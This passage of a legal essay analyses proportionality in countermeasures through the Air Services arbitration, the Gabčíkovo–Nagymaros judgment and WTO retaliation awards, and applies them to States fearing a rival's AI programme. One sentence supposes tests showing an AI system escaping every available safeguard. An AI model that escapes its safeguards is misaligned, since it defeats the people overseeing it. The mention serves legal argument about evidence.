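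It is unclear which of the two measures was heavier. The American order looks lighter by number of flights, three a week against six, but the Commission's commentary describes it as "rather more severe" in its economic effect on the French airlines. The United Nations text of the commentary gives no figures for this, and the arbitrators had none, but it is plausible. Air France would have lost its Los Angeles service altogether, while Pan Am could still fly to London, and on to Paris if it kept to aircraft of the same size. If the Commission is right, the question of principle justified the greater loss to the French airlines, though the difference was probably not enormous.

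The order was also easier to accept because it concerned air routes, as the French refusal did, and suspended the route that France had received in the 1960 exchange. The arbitrators wrote that countermeasures aim to restore equality between the parties, and that this one restored the symmetry of their original positions "in a negative way".

The order was also to last as long as the French refusal, so the United States never had to predict Pan Am's total loss. In each week of deadlock, Pan Am would have lost six flights in each direction and Air France three, and if France had given way after a month, both losses would have stopped. A State that fears a single disaster has no weekly loss to match, so it has to choose the size of its response in advance, from an estimate.

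### Reuter's doubts

The Commission's commentary refers to Reuter as "dissenting", which is slightly misleading. He dissented on Pan Am's rights because he thought the two governments had knowingly left the question of third countries open in 1946 and arbitrators should not answer it for them. But he voted with the other two arbitrators on the American order, and he agreed that questions of principle counted towards proportionality.

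But Reuter wanted arbitrators to consider those questions "in the light of their probable effects", and to assess what the dispute was really about rather than only the facts before them. Pan Am had first written to the French authorities in October 1977 with a more ambitious plan, which according to Reuter involved combining several services in London. The following March, France refused a narrower request, which Pan Am had justified by late deliveries from Boeing. The tribunal raised the question of whether the quarrel concerned a temporary technical problem or the beginnings of a new network of routes in that part of the world, but did not answer it. Reuter concluded that one could still have "serious doubts" about proportionality, because the tribunal had been unable to assess it definitely.

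Reuter's test resembles an expected loss. Suppose the French refusal cost American airlines 2 million dollars a year, and 30 other governments might copy it at the same cost. If the United States could count the whole threat to its other agreements, its injury would be 62 million dollars. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that the others would follow, the probable effect would be 6 million and the total injury 8 million. A countermeasure that cost France 40 million would be smaller than the injury on the first calculation and five times as large on the second. The majority's paragraph does not indicate which calculation to use, but Reuter's wording supports the second.

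Reuter's version seems better because it allows a State to count effects that have not happened yet if there is some reason to expect them. But it is only one arbitrator's observation on an advisory question, and he did not say how probable an effect must be or what result his test would have given. The Commission quoted his doubts in a footnote and did not put "probable effects" into Article 51.

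### Losses that lay in the future

The United States had argued that the arbitrators should not consider its order, because the order was withdrawn before it took effect and had injured nobody. The arbitrators replied that the withdrawal was irrelevant, because the question concerned what the United States had done before the agreement of 11 July. The order would have caused an injury if it had gone ahead, and they were willing to judge it by that injury.

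Pan Am's losses were also partly hypothetical. The airline lost what the award calls "projected services", and with them the fares of people who might not have bought tickets. So the award supports the view that a loss can count even if it is future income that nobody can calculate accurately.

The case offers limited guidance on feared catastrophes. When the United States issued its orders, the French police had already turned an aircraft back. Pan Am had filed a timetable and had flown the route in earlier years, so there was little doubt that cancelling six flights a week would cost it money. Only the amount was uncertain, as it was for the car factory near Liège in the Naulilaa arbitration. With a feared catastrophe, it is uncertain whether there will be any loss, and the arbitrators never had to multiply a loss by the chance that it would happen.

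The arbitrators counted Air France's expected loss, but that also does not clearly mean a State may count the loss it fears for itself. A State that has to consider the damage its countermeasure would do has a reason to hold back, whereas counting the damage it fears allows it to do more. The damage from a countermeasure is also usually easier to forecast. The United States knew which flights it was going to stop, but a government can only guess what another State's conduct will lead to.

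Money could also compensate for Pan Am's loss. When the airline asked an administrative court in Paris to suspend the French decision, the court refused because applying the decision would not cause irreparable harm. The arbitrators therefore did not have to consider whether a harm that has not yet happened deserves more weight if it would be irreparable.

A government that suspects a rival of a breach might be more encouraged by the word "alleged". The arbitrators repeatedly wrote of an alleged breach, and held that a State may take countermeasures when a situation amounts to a breach "in one State's view". The International Court of Justice used similar language in 1980, in the case about the American hostages in Tehran. Damrosch recalls that the Court described American sanctions as a response to what the United States "believed to be grave and manifest violations" by Iran. If belief were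 enough, the Commission's later rule that a State acts at its own peril would be wrong.

Neither the hostages case nor the 1978 award had to deal with a mistaken belief that a breach had occurred. The United States was right about the breach in the hostages case, and in 1978 the arbitrators had just accepted that Pan Am could change aircraft in London. The doubt in 1978 was about the law. Both governments knew that the French police had sent the aircraft back, but they disagreed about whether France had the right to do so. A State that fears a future breach is unsure whether the act will take place, and the award does not address that uncertainty.

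There is also a risk that States will find breaches when it suits them. *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* mentions a dispute with the Netherlands in 1974 and 1975, in which the United States used a new interpretation of a standard clause as grounds for retaliation. Even Damrosch, who had defended the American measures against France, thought a tribunal might well have rejected that interpretation.

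The arbitrators mentioned unforeseeable harm once, when they described the world's air services as an extremely sensitive system in which disturbances can have "wide and unforeseeable consequences". They took this as a reason to settle such disputes quickly, and did not suggest that it justified a heavier response. They also warned that countermeasures can lead to escalation, and asked States to use them with great moderation while making a genuine effort to settle the dispute.

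### How much a principle can add

For a State that has lost little so far, the arbitrators' treatment of principle is more useful than their treatment of the airlines' losses. The French position mattered to the United States beyond Pan Am's route, presumably because it might spread to other agreements, though it had not yet done so. The arbitrators did not ask for proof that any other government had adopted or was considering the French view. They allowed a possible future effect to count, at least indirectly, without estimating its probability.

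The principle at stake in 1978 was the meaning of a treaty. France and the United States disagreed about what a silence in their agreement meant, and three lawyers could answer that question. Their answer also removed much of the threat to the other agreements, since France could no longer claim that its reading was as good as the American one. However much is at stake, a prediction that some activity will end in disaster is a claim about facts, and a tribunal's ruling cannot make it true or false. If several States had accepted the same limit on AI training, a dispute over the meaning of that limit would be closer to the 1978 dispute than a dispute over whether AI is dangerous would be.

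The agreements that made the principle important already existed. Their number and the traffic they covered could have been estimated, but nobody did this for the arbitrators. On the meaning of the 1946 treaty, the United States had referred the arbitrators to thousands of gauge changes under its other agreements. They were "extremely hesitant" to draw firm conclusions from these without studying each agreement, which they had no time to do. A few pages later, they relied on the number of agreements to show how important the question was. These positions are consistent, because one can see that a question matters without knowing its answer. But the arbitrators were much less demanding about the size of the injury than about the meaning of the treaty.

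One may also object that France was held responsible for what other governments might do. The World Trade Organization's cotton yarn ruling of 2001 took a much stricter view of causation. The Air Services arbitrators could perhaps have replied that France's example would have encouraged other governments and so caused part of the later harm. That would justify counting some, but hardly all, of the threat to the other agreements.

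The same reasoning can turn a countermeasure into a warning to third countries. The arbitrators asked whether the United States had meant to make an example of France, which would have made its order somewhat like a sanction. They found no clear answer and doubted that the officials responsible had thought about it very carefully. The question would matter more today because Article 49 allows countermeasures only to induce compliance, and a State that justifies a heavy response by what others might do if it stayed passive comes close to admitting another purpose.

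France had a principle of its own at stake, control over its airspace. Reuter thought this principle applied wherever the 1946 treaty was silent, although he did not think it left France free to refuse every change of aircraft. In its paragraph, the majority measures the importance of the issue only by American policy. A tribunal applying Article 51 would have more reason to consider both sides, because the article refers to the "rights in question".

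The award also does not support a very large adjustment for principle. Pan Am had lost a service of six flights a week, and the arbitrators used principle to justify stopping three flights a week on a comparable route. Even if the American order cost more than Pan Am's loss, the two amounts were similar in scale. A State that had lost 1 million dollars could not infer from the award that an important principle entitled it to do 100 million dollars' worth of damage. The arbitrators did not have to consider a breach that had cost nobody anything, so they did not decide whether a question of principle alone can support a countermeasure.

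## Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros: a feared disaster and a diverted river

A question of principle helped the State that took countermeasures in the Air Services arbitration, but it counted against the State that took them in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube because it feared an ecological disaster, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river. The Court held that both had acted unlawfully. Its reasoning about Hungary is probably the closest an international court has come to judging a speculative catastrophe. Its reasoning about Czechoslovakia shows how a right can decide whether a countermeasure is too large even when nobody has measured that right's value.

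### A joint project on the Danube

Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty on 16 September 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on about 200 km of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted electricity, easier navigation and flood protection. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold back the river and send most of it through a canal in Czechoslovakia to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. They planned a second dam, with a 158-megawatt station, further downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. The two States would split the costs and the electricity equally, own the main works jointly and run them as "a single and indivisible operational system".

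Gabčíkovo was designed to run mainly in "peak mode", storing water in a reservoir of 60 square kilometres and releasing it through the turbines when demand for electricity was highest. The dam at Nagymaros would even out the surges. The treaty obliged both States to protect water quality, nature and fishing, but left most of the means to a joint plan that they could amend.

In February 1989 the two governments agreed to speed up the work, but in May, after intense criticism of the project at home, Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros. It suspended work at Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros in October. In the spring of 1989 the upstream dams at Gabčíkovo and Dunakiliti were already 85 and 90 per cent complete, while Nagymaros had little more than some dykes and a temporary barrier to keep water off the building site. In 1991 Czechoslovakia's president also criticised the project,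 calling it a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument which is against nature", but he added that the power station already existed.

Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work while it looked for alternatives. One of these, Variant C, did not need Hungary's cooperation. Czechoslovakia would dam the Danube at Čunovo, about 10 km upstream of Dunakiliti, where it owned both banks, and feed the existing canal from a smaller reservoir. Construction began in November 1991. Hungary declared the treaty terminated from 25 May 1992. In the last week of October 1992, Czechoslovakia closed the riverbed and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the canal. Slovakia inherited the project when Czechoslovakia broke up, and in 1993 it agreed with Hungary to take the dispute to the Court.

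### What Hungary feared

Hungary said it had stopped work because of a "state of ecological necessity". Under the original plan, the old riverbed would have received as little as 50 cubic metres of water a second, or 200 in the growing season if needed. Hungary predicted that groundwater levels would fall across the Szigetköz, a plain of river channels on its side of the border, that the channels would silt up, and that the plants and animals there would die out. It also feared that the dam at Nagymaros would erode the riverbed downstream and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

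The Court's Hungarian judge, Herczegh (1997), was the only one of the fifteen who thought Hungary had been entitled to stop. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, he pointed out that there were more than 500 of these wells, and that the city's two million inhabitants, a fifth of the country's population, could drink the water untreated.

The Court took the law of necessity from the International Law Commission's draft of the time and listed its five conditions in paragraph 52. The State pleading necessity must be protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and breaking its obligation must be the only way to do so. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other State, and the State pleading necessity must not have helped to bring the situation about. That State must meet all five conditions and is not the sole judge of whether it has.

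A plea of necessity would have excused Hungary only while the danger lasted. The duty to build would then have revived, and Hungary accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner. But a government that fears a rival's lawful activity can at least invoke the plea.

### Why uncertain, long-term danger did not suffice

The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest. The harder question was whether that interest was in peril. In paragraph 54 the Court explained that a peril is a risk rather than actual damage, so a State need not wait for the harm to happen. But it must be possible to establish the peril when the State acts, and "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is not enough. The Court added that imminence means much more than possibility.

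Both governments had submitted extensive scientific material, but the Court did not decide whose was better because it thought Hungary's own evidence was insufficient. The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros depended on how far the power station would operate in peak mode, and the two States had not yet settled the final rules for its operation. The expected damage in the Szigetköz would come mainly from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess.

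In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk of building the system as planned unacceptable, but admitted that nobody could be certain harm would follow. It also wrote that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was completed. The Court quoted this as evidence that Hungary had not established the peril. That is a fair reading, but it put Hungary in an awkward position, because the best evidence of the danger would come only after the works that might cause it were running. The same could easily be true of an AI system whose most worrying behaviour appears only at full scale.

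The Court and Judge Herczegh drew opposite conclusions about the wells from the same facts. Dredging before 1980 had deepened the riverbed near Budapest. The Court reasoned that much of the peril had therefore already materialised and could not have come entirely from the project. Herczegh replied that the dredging had caused serious damage, that the riverbed had recovered naturally after it stopped, and that the dam would have the same effect as the dredging. His use of the dredging seems more persuasive as evidence of how the harm would occur. But it did not answer the Court's other objection, that Hungary could have put gravel into the river below the dam or treated river water for drinking. It did not matter that these measures would cost more than the wells.

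Hungary also had alternatives upstream. It controlled the Dunakiliti dam, and the treaty allowed it to take extra water if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity. Negotiations were still going on. Finally, the Court held that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if it had proved one, because it had helped bring it about, among other things by asking for the work to be sped up and then suspending it three months later. The Court rejected the plea on all these grounds and ruled against Hungary on the suspension and abandonment by fourteen votes to one.

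The Court did not let the seriousness of the feared harm make up for doubts about whether it would happen. Writing about the Szigetköz in paragraph 56, it said that however grave the peril might have been, it was difficult to see it as sufficiently certain in 1989. In an expected-loss calculation, by contrast, a 5 per cent chance that two million people lose their water is equal to the certain loss of water for 100,000. Under the Court's approach, the certain loss might qualify as a grave and imminent peril, while the 5 per cent chance probably would not. This reasoning may not extend to the worst cases, because nobody gave the Court a probability, Budapest could have treated its water, and the judges did not have to consider a harm that would leave nobody to repair it.

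### What would make a distant peril imminent

Paragraph 54 also helps States worried about long-term dangers. The Court wrote that a long-term peril might be "imminent" as soon as it is established that its realization, "however far off it might be, is not thereby any less certain and inevitable". So distance in time does not by itself defeat the plea. The Court did not say that any actual danger met this standard, and its wording is tentative.

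"Inevitable" presumably means that the harm will happen unless somebody departs from current plans. It cannot mean that nothing would prevent the harm, because a State pleading necessity claims that its own act will prevent it. Suppose engineers find a crack in a dam above a town, measure its growth over several years, and calculate that the dam will fail in about twenty. If no repair is possible, the town's government can show both how the disaster will happen and that nothing already planned will stop it. Hungary would have come closer to showing this with agreed operating rules for the power station, measurements of erosion under similar conditions, and a calculation of when the wells would fail, preferably one that Czechoslovak experts accepted. It would also have had to show that adding gravel to the river and treating the water would not work.

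For an AI programme, the most relevant evidence would concern a particular system and its developer's plans for it. Repeated tests showing that the system escapes every available safeguard, together with the developer's commitment to release it anyway, would be much stronger evidence than a survey in which experts put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Even if a forecast of 50 per cent were accurate, the disaster might well not happen.

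The Court is less clear about how much certainty it requires when the danger is near. In paragraph 56 it asked only whether the peril was "sufficiently certain", which sounds less strict than "certain and inevitable". Herczegh defined a grave peril as a "strong likelihood" of very extensive damage. One plausible reading is that a State needs more certainty the further off the harm is, but neither the Court nor Herczegh gave a percentage.

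These statements concern necessity and do not determine what counts as an "injury suffered" under Article 51. One can reasonably argue for a lower standard there, because the target of a countermeasure has committed a breach and so has a weaker claim to protection than the innocent State that a plea of necessity may affect. A tribunal might therefore accept a well-supported risk as part of the injury even if that risk would not support a plea of necessity. But it would be surprising if a government could treat a danger as injury when it could show only the "mere apprehension" that the Court dismissed.

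Hungary also invoked precaution, arguing that the duty not to damage another State's territory had developed into a duty of prevention owed to all States, and that this allowed it to end the treaty. The Court replied that the two States had to take new environmental standards into account through negotiation under the treaty. In paragraph 140 it called for "vigilance and prevention" because environmental damage is often irreversible and compensation has limits as a remedy. This passage concerns how Hungary and Slovakia should run the existing works in future. Herczegh regretted that the Court had not applied the same principle when it judged Hungary's decision to stop work.

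### Building the dam was not yet a breach

From November 1991 to October 1992, Czechoslovakia built the works it needed to divert the Danube but did not yet divert it. The Court held that this construction was lawful and that the breach began only when Czechoslovakia dammed the river. It explained in paragraph 79 that the work took place on Czechoslovakia's own territory and did not predetermine the final decision, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned it if the two States had reached an agreement. The Court added that preparatory actions often precede a wrongful act but "are not to be confused with the act or offence itself".

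This distinction defeated one of Hungary's main reasons for ending the treaty. Hungary sent its notice of termination on 19 May 1992, when Variant C was well under way and Czechoslovakia was refusing to pause the work. In paragraphs 108 and 109, the Court called the notice "premature" because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty and its acts had not yet injured Hungary. The diversion Hungary had predicted happened five months later, but predicting the breach correctly did not entitle Hungary to act as if it had already occurred. The Court added that Hungary's own earlier breach would have prevented it from ending the treaty in any case.

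That ruling was about termination, but a countermeasure in May 1992 would surely have failed for the same reason, because under paragraph 83 a countermeasure must also respond to a previous wrongful act.

Several judges disliked the distinction between building and operating Variant C. The Court voted nine to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build it. In his separate opinion, Bedjaoui (1997) argued that the unlawfulness of the diversion made every step of the construction unlawful too. This argument would let a court condemn the construction afterwards, but it is doubtful that it would have helped Hungary in May 1992, because the diversion had not yet happened. Oda (1997) took the opposite view in his dissent, voting that Czechoslovakia had been entitled both to build the works and to use them. Judge Parra-Aranguren, also dissenting, argued that even the diversion was not wrongful,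 because the treaty's rules on joint operation made sense only if Hungary was willing to cooperate (International Court of Justice, 1997).

The majority's line between preparation and breach worked reasonably well for the Danube. The last step was visible and separate from the others, and in April 1992 the Czechoslovak prime minister wrote that there was still time for an agreement before the damming in October. An AI programme might not have such a pause. If the relevant obligation forbids releasing a dangerous system, then buying chips, building a data centre and perhaps even training the system are all preparation, and a rival is not entitled to take countermeasures against them. If the States have agreed not to build a data centre above a certain size, construction itself can be the breach. How early a State can take countermeasures therefore depends heavily on what the States agreed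 to prohibit.

The Court's condition that the works must not predetermine the final decision leaves some room for argument. A worried State could say that a programme has gone beyond preparation once nobody can realistically stop it. But the Court gave no example of this, and it considered Czechoslovakia still free to abandon Variant C even after spending heavily on it.

Under the same rule, a State does not commit a breach merely by preparing a countermeasure. It could draft an order freezing a rival's assets, for example, or set up an alternative to a joint project. Planting dormant code would be harder to defend as mere preparation, because it would take place in the rival's computers and might already violate the rival's rights.

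### Why Variant C failed

Slovakia's main defence of Variant C was that when one party makes a treaty impossible to carry out as written, the other may apply it as closely as possible. It did not rely mainly on countermeasures, since that would have meant admitting that Variant C was otherwise unlawful. The Court replied that even if such a principle of close application existed, it could operate only within the limits of the treaty. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to a joint system, which one of them could not create alone. Slovakia also argued that Czechoslovakia had a duty to reduce its losses. The Court said that failing to do so might lower the compensation a State could claim, but that the duty could not justify an otherwise wrongful act.

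The Court then considered Slovakia's alternative plea that Variant C was a countermeasure. Hungary's refusal to carry out its share of the works was a prior wrongful act, and Czechoslovakia had asked it many times to resume, which met the first two conditions. The third condition was proportionality, which the Court worded much as Article 51 later did, but without mentioning the gravity of the breach.

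In paragraph 85 the Court assessed proportionality by considering the rights in question. It quoted a 1929 judgment about the river Oder, in which its predecessor had held that all the States along a navigable river have equal rights to use it. The Court said that this principle had since been strengthened for uses other than navigation. It held that Variant C was disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource on its own and so deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the Danube, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz.

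Czechoslovakia had appropriated between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water, essentially for its own benefit, before returning it to the main riverbed (paragraph 78). Slovakia answered that Hungary had agreed to much the same diversion in 1977. The Court accepted that Hungary had agreed to a diversion, but only as part of a joint operation whose benefits both States would share. Hungary broke the law by withdrawing from that operation, but it did not thereby forfeit its basic right to a fair share of the river.

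Having found Variant C disproportionate, the Court did not decide whether it was reversible. Vereshchetin (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, thought it was. He cited a 1992 report by independent experts, who believed that Czechoslovakia could in theory remove most of the structures for at least 30 per cent of what it had paid to build them. By 1997 the power station had been running for nearly five years. The Court thought it would be "out of touch with reality" to order the works at Čunovo demolished if they could serve the treaty's aims, so the "provisional solution" had become fairly permanent in practice.

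### Did the Court have a method?

The obvious criticism of paragraph 85 is that the Court never states how large Czechoslovakia's injury was. In paragraph 72 it had acknowledged that Czechoslovakia had made vast investments, and that leaving the system unused would have led to considerable financial losses and perhaps to serious environmental problems, but it left all of this out of the comparison. According to the Slovak figure that Vereshchetin quotes, Czechoslovakia had spent 2.3 billion US dollars on the project by May 1989, excluding lost electricity and the cost of protecting and eventually removing idle structures. A government cannot tell from the judgment how much weight the Court gave to this loss, or whether a diversion of 50 per cent would have been lawful.

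Vereshchetin proposed a more explicit method, comparing the economic effects of Hungary's breach with those of Variant C, then doing the same for the environmental effects and the use of the shared water. Hungary had given no figure for its economic losses. He thought Variant C might be better for the environment than the original project because its reservoir was smaller and it did not use peak mode, whereas abandoning the project would have left an empty canal and dangerous idle structures. Hungary's breach had also prevented Czechoslovakia from using its own share of the water as agreed. He accepted that Czechoslovakia should perhaps have left more water in the old riverbed, but thought this could not by itself make the whole measure disproportionate.

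His method is easier to follow than the Court's, and it takes Czechoslovakia's own right to the river more seriously. But he does not explain how to combine the three comparisons if their results conflict. The environmental result also depends on the baseline, because Variant C looks better compared with the original project than with an undammed river. And he wanted to confine all the comparisons to November 1991 through October 1992. Czechoslovakia closed the river only in the last days of that period, so this would leave out nearly all the harm the diversion did to Hungary.

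The best reply to the criticism is in the United Nations text of the Commission's commentary, which explains that the Court considered the "quality or character" of the rights as a matter of principle and did not assess proportionality only in quantitative terms. On this view, the Court did not need a figure for Czechoslovakia's loss, because even a very large financial loss would not have entitled Czechoslovakia to take over a shared river.

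The rest of the judgment supports this explanation. The Court held that, unless the two States agreed otherwise, they should run the dam at Čunovo together and share its benefits equally, which would bring Variant C into line with the treaty. It did not tell Slovakia to close the canal, though the States would still have to negotiate how much water to release into the old riverbed. If joint control could make the same dam lawful, Czechoslovakia's main fault was taking control for itself. The amount of water diverted still mattered to some extent, since the Court referred in paragraph 86 to a unilateral diversion "of this magnitude".

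The reply explains the result better than it guides other cases. It shows that some rights can outweigh a large financial injury, but the Court did not say which ones, or how to proceed when both States can claim an important right. Like the Air Services arbitrators, the Court looked mainly at one side, dwelling on Hungary's right to the Danube and saying almost nothing in its comparison about Czechoslovakia's. A government that wanted to protect its population from a rival's AI programme would presumably claim that its people's right to life matters more than anything the rival could lose. Paragraph 85 does not rule out this claim, but Czechoslovakia had already infringed Hungary's right by taking the water, so Hungary did not have to argue that an infringement might happen.

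The Court treated predicted and actual harm to the Szigetköz differently. Hungary predicted in 1989 that the original project would ruin the area, but the Court found the danger too uncertain to excuse a breach. When the Court assessed Variant C, it counted the diversion's effects on the same area, although it did not measure them. By then the diversion had happened and its effects were continuing. As in the Naulilaa arbitration, the judges were willing to be vague about the size of a harm once they were satisfied that it existed.

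Vereshchetin was more sympathetic to countermeasures than the majority, but no more willing to count speculative harm. Hungary had asked for compensation for possible future damage from Variant C. He answered that uncertain long-term losses, "let alone the mere potential risk of such losses", were not commensurable with Czechoslovakia's real and imminent threat of having to write off its investment. The write-off was also partly a future loss, but he thought it would inevitably follow if the States abandoned the project. His distinction resembles the one in paragraph 54, where the Court allowed a distant peril to count if it was certain to occur. Neither he nor the majority suggested counting an uncertain loss in proportion to its probability.

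## Trade arbitrations: putting figures on uncertain losses

Arbitrators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) must be more precise about the size of a loss than the judges in the Danube case were, because they decide how much retaliation a government may take, usually as a sum of money per year. Some of these losses are sales that never took place, which nobody can observe directly.

When a member loses a WTO case and does not comply, the complaining member can ask for permission to suspend "concessions or other obligations", for example by charging higher tariffs than it had promised. If the two disagree about the amount, arbitrators settle it. Howse and Staiger, in *United States*, quote the general standard from Article 22.4 of the WTO's dispute rules, under which the retaliation must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", roughly the trade benefits that the breach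 took away. Separate rules apply to subsidies. The United Nations text quotes a panel that held in 2000 that members may retaliate over trade breaches only within the WTO's own procedure. All these rules bind only WTO members in WTO disputes, so a government that disrupted a rival's laboratory could not rely on the arbitrators' awards as authority. The awards are still useful as evidence of method, because the arbitrators had to explain how they calculated an amount from a breach, and some of them compared their rules with Article 51.

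### A deterrent effect that nobody could measure

The Anti-Dumping Act of 1916 was a US law against selling imports far below their normal value to injure a domestic industry. It allowed criminal penalties, and injured American companies could sue for three times their losses plus legal costs. In 2000 the WTO found that the Act broke its rules on dumping, which do not permit remedies of this kind. The United States left the Act in force, and the European Communities (EC), the predecessor of the European Union, asked to retaliate.

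The EC had trouble showing what the Act had cost it. According to *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* (Spamann 2006), no American court had ever given judgment against a European importer under the Act. The first award of triple damages came in December 2003, during the arbitration, against a Japanese defendant. Some European companies had paid to settle lawsuits, but the terms were confidential. The EC also argued that the threat of being sued had a "chilling effect" on importers, who presumably sold less or charged more as a result.

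In February 2004 the arbitrators refused to count the chilling effect because they considered it too speculative and remote. They wanted "credible, factual, and verifiable" information, according to a summary by Japan's trade ministry (METI, 2004).

In a footnote to their decision, published as *World Trade Organization (WTO): United States ― Anti-Dumping Act of 1916* (2004), the arbitrators wrote that they took "no position" on whether the Act had a chilling effect. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) nevertheless claimed, in its *Statement of Richard Mills Regarding the 1916 Act Arbitration Award*, that they had found the EU had "failed to demonstrate" one. METI adds that the arbitrators rejected the American argument that the EC's injury was zero. The EC could therefore have an injury and still not be allowed to retaliate for it until it had a figure.

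The arbitrators were just as strict about a loss that was easier to imagine. An Iowa court had ordered the Japanese company to pay 31.5 million dollars. The same American competitor had also sued European companies, but they had settled a year earlier. The EC argued that, going by the Japanese award, the European companies could have faced damages of up to 100 million dollars. The arbitrators declined to "extrapolate". This claim was harder to reject than the one about the chilling effect, since a court had put a value on a similar claim. But the European companies had settled, so the 100 million was only a loss they might have suffered.

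The arbitrators allowed the EC to count the amount of any final judgment against a European company, and any settlement whose terms became known. There were no such judgments yet, and neither government had been able to obtain the settlement terms. Agence Europe's *WTO arbitrators agree on EU request for sanctions* (2004) reported the decision as a European success, while USTR stressed that the judgments so far came to "zero". Spamann concludes that the arbitrators had effectively rejected the request, and he seems to be right.

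Under this ruling, the permitted retaliation could grow as losses came to light. That makes sense for lawsuits, which arrive one at a time and rarely ruin a country. It would not help a State that fears a single disaster, because the loss could be calculated only after it was too late to prevent it. The arbitrators excluded any chilling effect because nobody could measure it, even though it would already have been occurring. A feared catastrophe cannot be measured either, and it has not yet happened.

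### Copying the breach

The EC had tried to avoid measurement by proposing a European law against American imports, modelled on the 1916 Act but without the criminal penalties. The arbitrators did not accept that the similarity proved the two laws were equivalent. They reasoned that identical laws can have different effects in different markets, and that the EC's proposal had no monetary limit.

Spamann calls this "a low point in WTO jurisprudence". He argues that if two laws are identical, we can know that their expected effects are equal even if nobody can calculate them. This works only if such a law operates in much the same way in the United States and Europe, and he thinks the United States should have had to prove that it did not. The arbitrators themselves noted that if the 1916 Act had a chilling effect, the European version presumably would too.

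Howse and Staiger reach a similar conclusion from the wording. They argue that drafters who wanted to compare two sums of money would more naturally have written "equal" than "equivalent", which suits things with no common measure. They accept that economic effects are relevant, but do not accept that these must always set the limit on countermeasures, whatever the gravity of the breach. They consider the 1916 Act a particularly good case for matching one obligation with another, because the economic effects on both sides were so speculative.

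Copying the breach is attractive to a State that cannot measure its injury. If a rival turns away its inspectors, the State can turn away the rival's without having to put a monetary value on an inspection. But copying is a poor option when the breach is itself dangerous. A State that answers an unsafe experiment with an equally unsafe one matches the breach exactly, but adds a second experiment that might go wrong.

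### What trade would have been without the breach

In *US–Upland Cotton*, Brazil complained that US subsidies led American farmers to grow too much cotton, which lowered the price for everyone else. The WTO agreed, and in 2008 it found that the United States had not complied. In August 2009 the arbitrator issued two decisions, one on prohibited subsidies and one on "actionable" subsidies, which are open to challenge only if they harm another member. According to McGivern (2009), the decisions together allowed Brazil to retaliate by $294.7 million a year, while Brazil had sought $2.681 billion. MercoPress' *WTO confirms ruling favouring Brazil in cotton dispute with US* (2009) gives Brazil's demand as $4 billion, a figure from documents Brazil had filed about three years earlier.

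Calculating the loss caused by a subsidy requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the breach. For the subsidies that encouraged overproduction, this means estimating how much less cotton American farmers would have grown, how far the world price would then have risen, and what the higher price would have been worth to Brazil. Suppose Brazil sold a million tons at 1,000 dollars a ton, and the price without the subsidies would have been 1,050. Its loss on those sales would be 50 million dollars. Economists can infer the unobserved price of 1,050 from how farmers and buyers reacted to past price changes.

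The result depends on the year one chooses. USTR's *Oral Statement of the United States* (2009) argued that the cotton market had changed dramatically over several years, in ways that contradicted the basis of Brazil's claims. The result also depends on whose losses count. Brazil said that West African farmers had been among those who suffered most, but the arbitrator counted only the harm to Brazil, which partly explains why the award was so much smaller than the request. In 2000, James Crawford had proposed the same limit for countermeasures in general.

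An earlier dispute, over beef, shows the arithmetic more clearly. The EC had banned meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones without first carrying out the risk assessment that WTO rules require. In 1999 arbitrators had to decide how much the ban was costing the United States and Canada, and Spamann reconstructs their calculation. The EC had a quota of 11,500 tons a year for high-quality beef from the two countries. The arbitrators assumed that exporters would have filled it without the ban, and assigned 92% to the United States and 8% to Canada, based on their shares of other markets. They multiplied the American share, 10,580 tons, by an estimated price and subtracted the value of actual American sales. Edible offal had no quota, so they started from average exports in 1986–88 and reduced them because Europeans were eating less of it after the mad cow crisis.

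Some of the inputs were little better than guesses. The United States said that a new European testing procedure had cut its remaining beef exports by 75 to 98 per cent, while the EC said it had only delayed them. According to Spamann, the arbitrators settled on 25 per cent "without further argument". He wonders whether WTO arbitrators simply average the two sides' positions, which would reward whichever side exaggerated more.

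The arbitrators in the beef case accepted rough guesses, while those in the 1916 Act case would not accept even a plausible extrapolation. This is probably partly because exporters had sold beef to Europe before the ban and were still selling it elsewhere, so the arbitrators could be confident that the ban had stopped some sales and only had to estimate how many. The 1916 Act had been in force for more than 80 years, so there was no useful earlier period to compare with, and there is even less to compare with when a catastrophe has never happened.

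Spamann also questions the arbitrators' assumption that the EC would have complied by lifting its ban. It could instead have carried out a proper risk assessment and kept the ban, in which case the exporters would have sold no more beef than before and the breach would have caused them no loss. A similar question could arise if a State breaks a promise to notify its neighbours before starting a dangerous project. If the project would have been nearly as dangerous with proper notice, the breach caused only the difference, though the neighbours might want to count the whole danger as their injury.

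Even "lost trade" can mean different things. Howse and Staiger point out that exporters may respond to a new tariff by cutting their prices. Suppose they sold 1,000 tons before the tariff, and would sell only 600 after it if they kept their old price. If they lower their price and sell 950, the lost trade is either 400 tons or 50, depending on the definition. Howse and Staiger also ask why arbitrators measure only trade and not the effect on welfare, since the same fall in trade might do little harm to one country and serious harm to another.

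The sums can look more exact than they are. In October 2020 arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate over subsidies to Boeing by up to $3,993,212,564 a year (Raja, 2020, *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation in Boeing dispute, says WTO*). The last few digits come from arithmetic, and no arbitrator can know to the nearest dollar what would have happened without a subsidy.

### Mexico's tax on sweeteners

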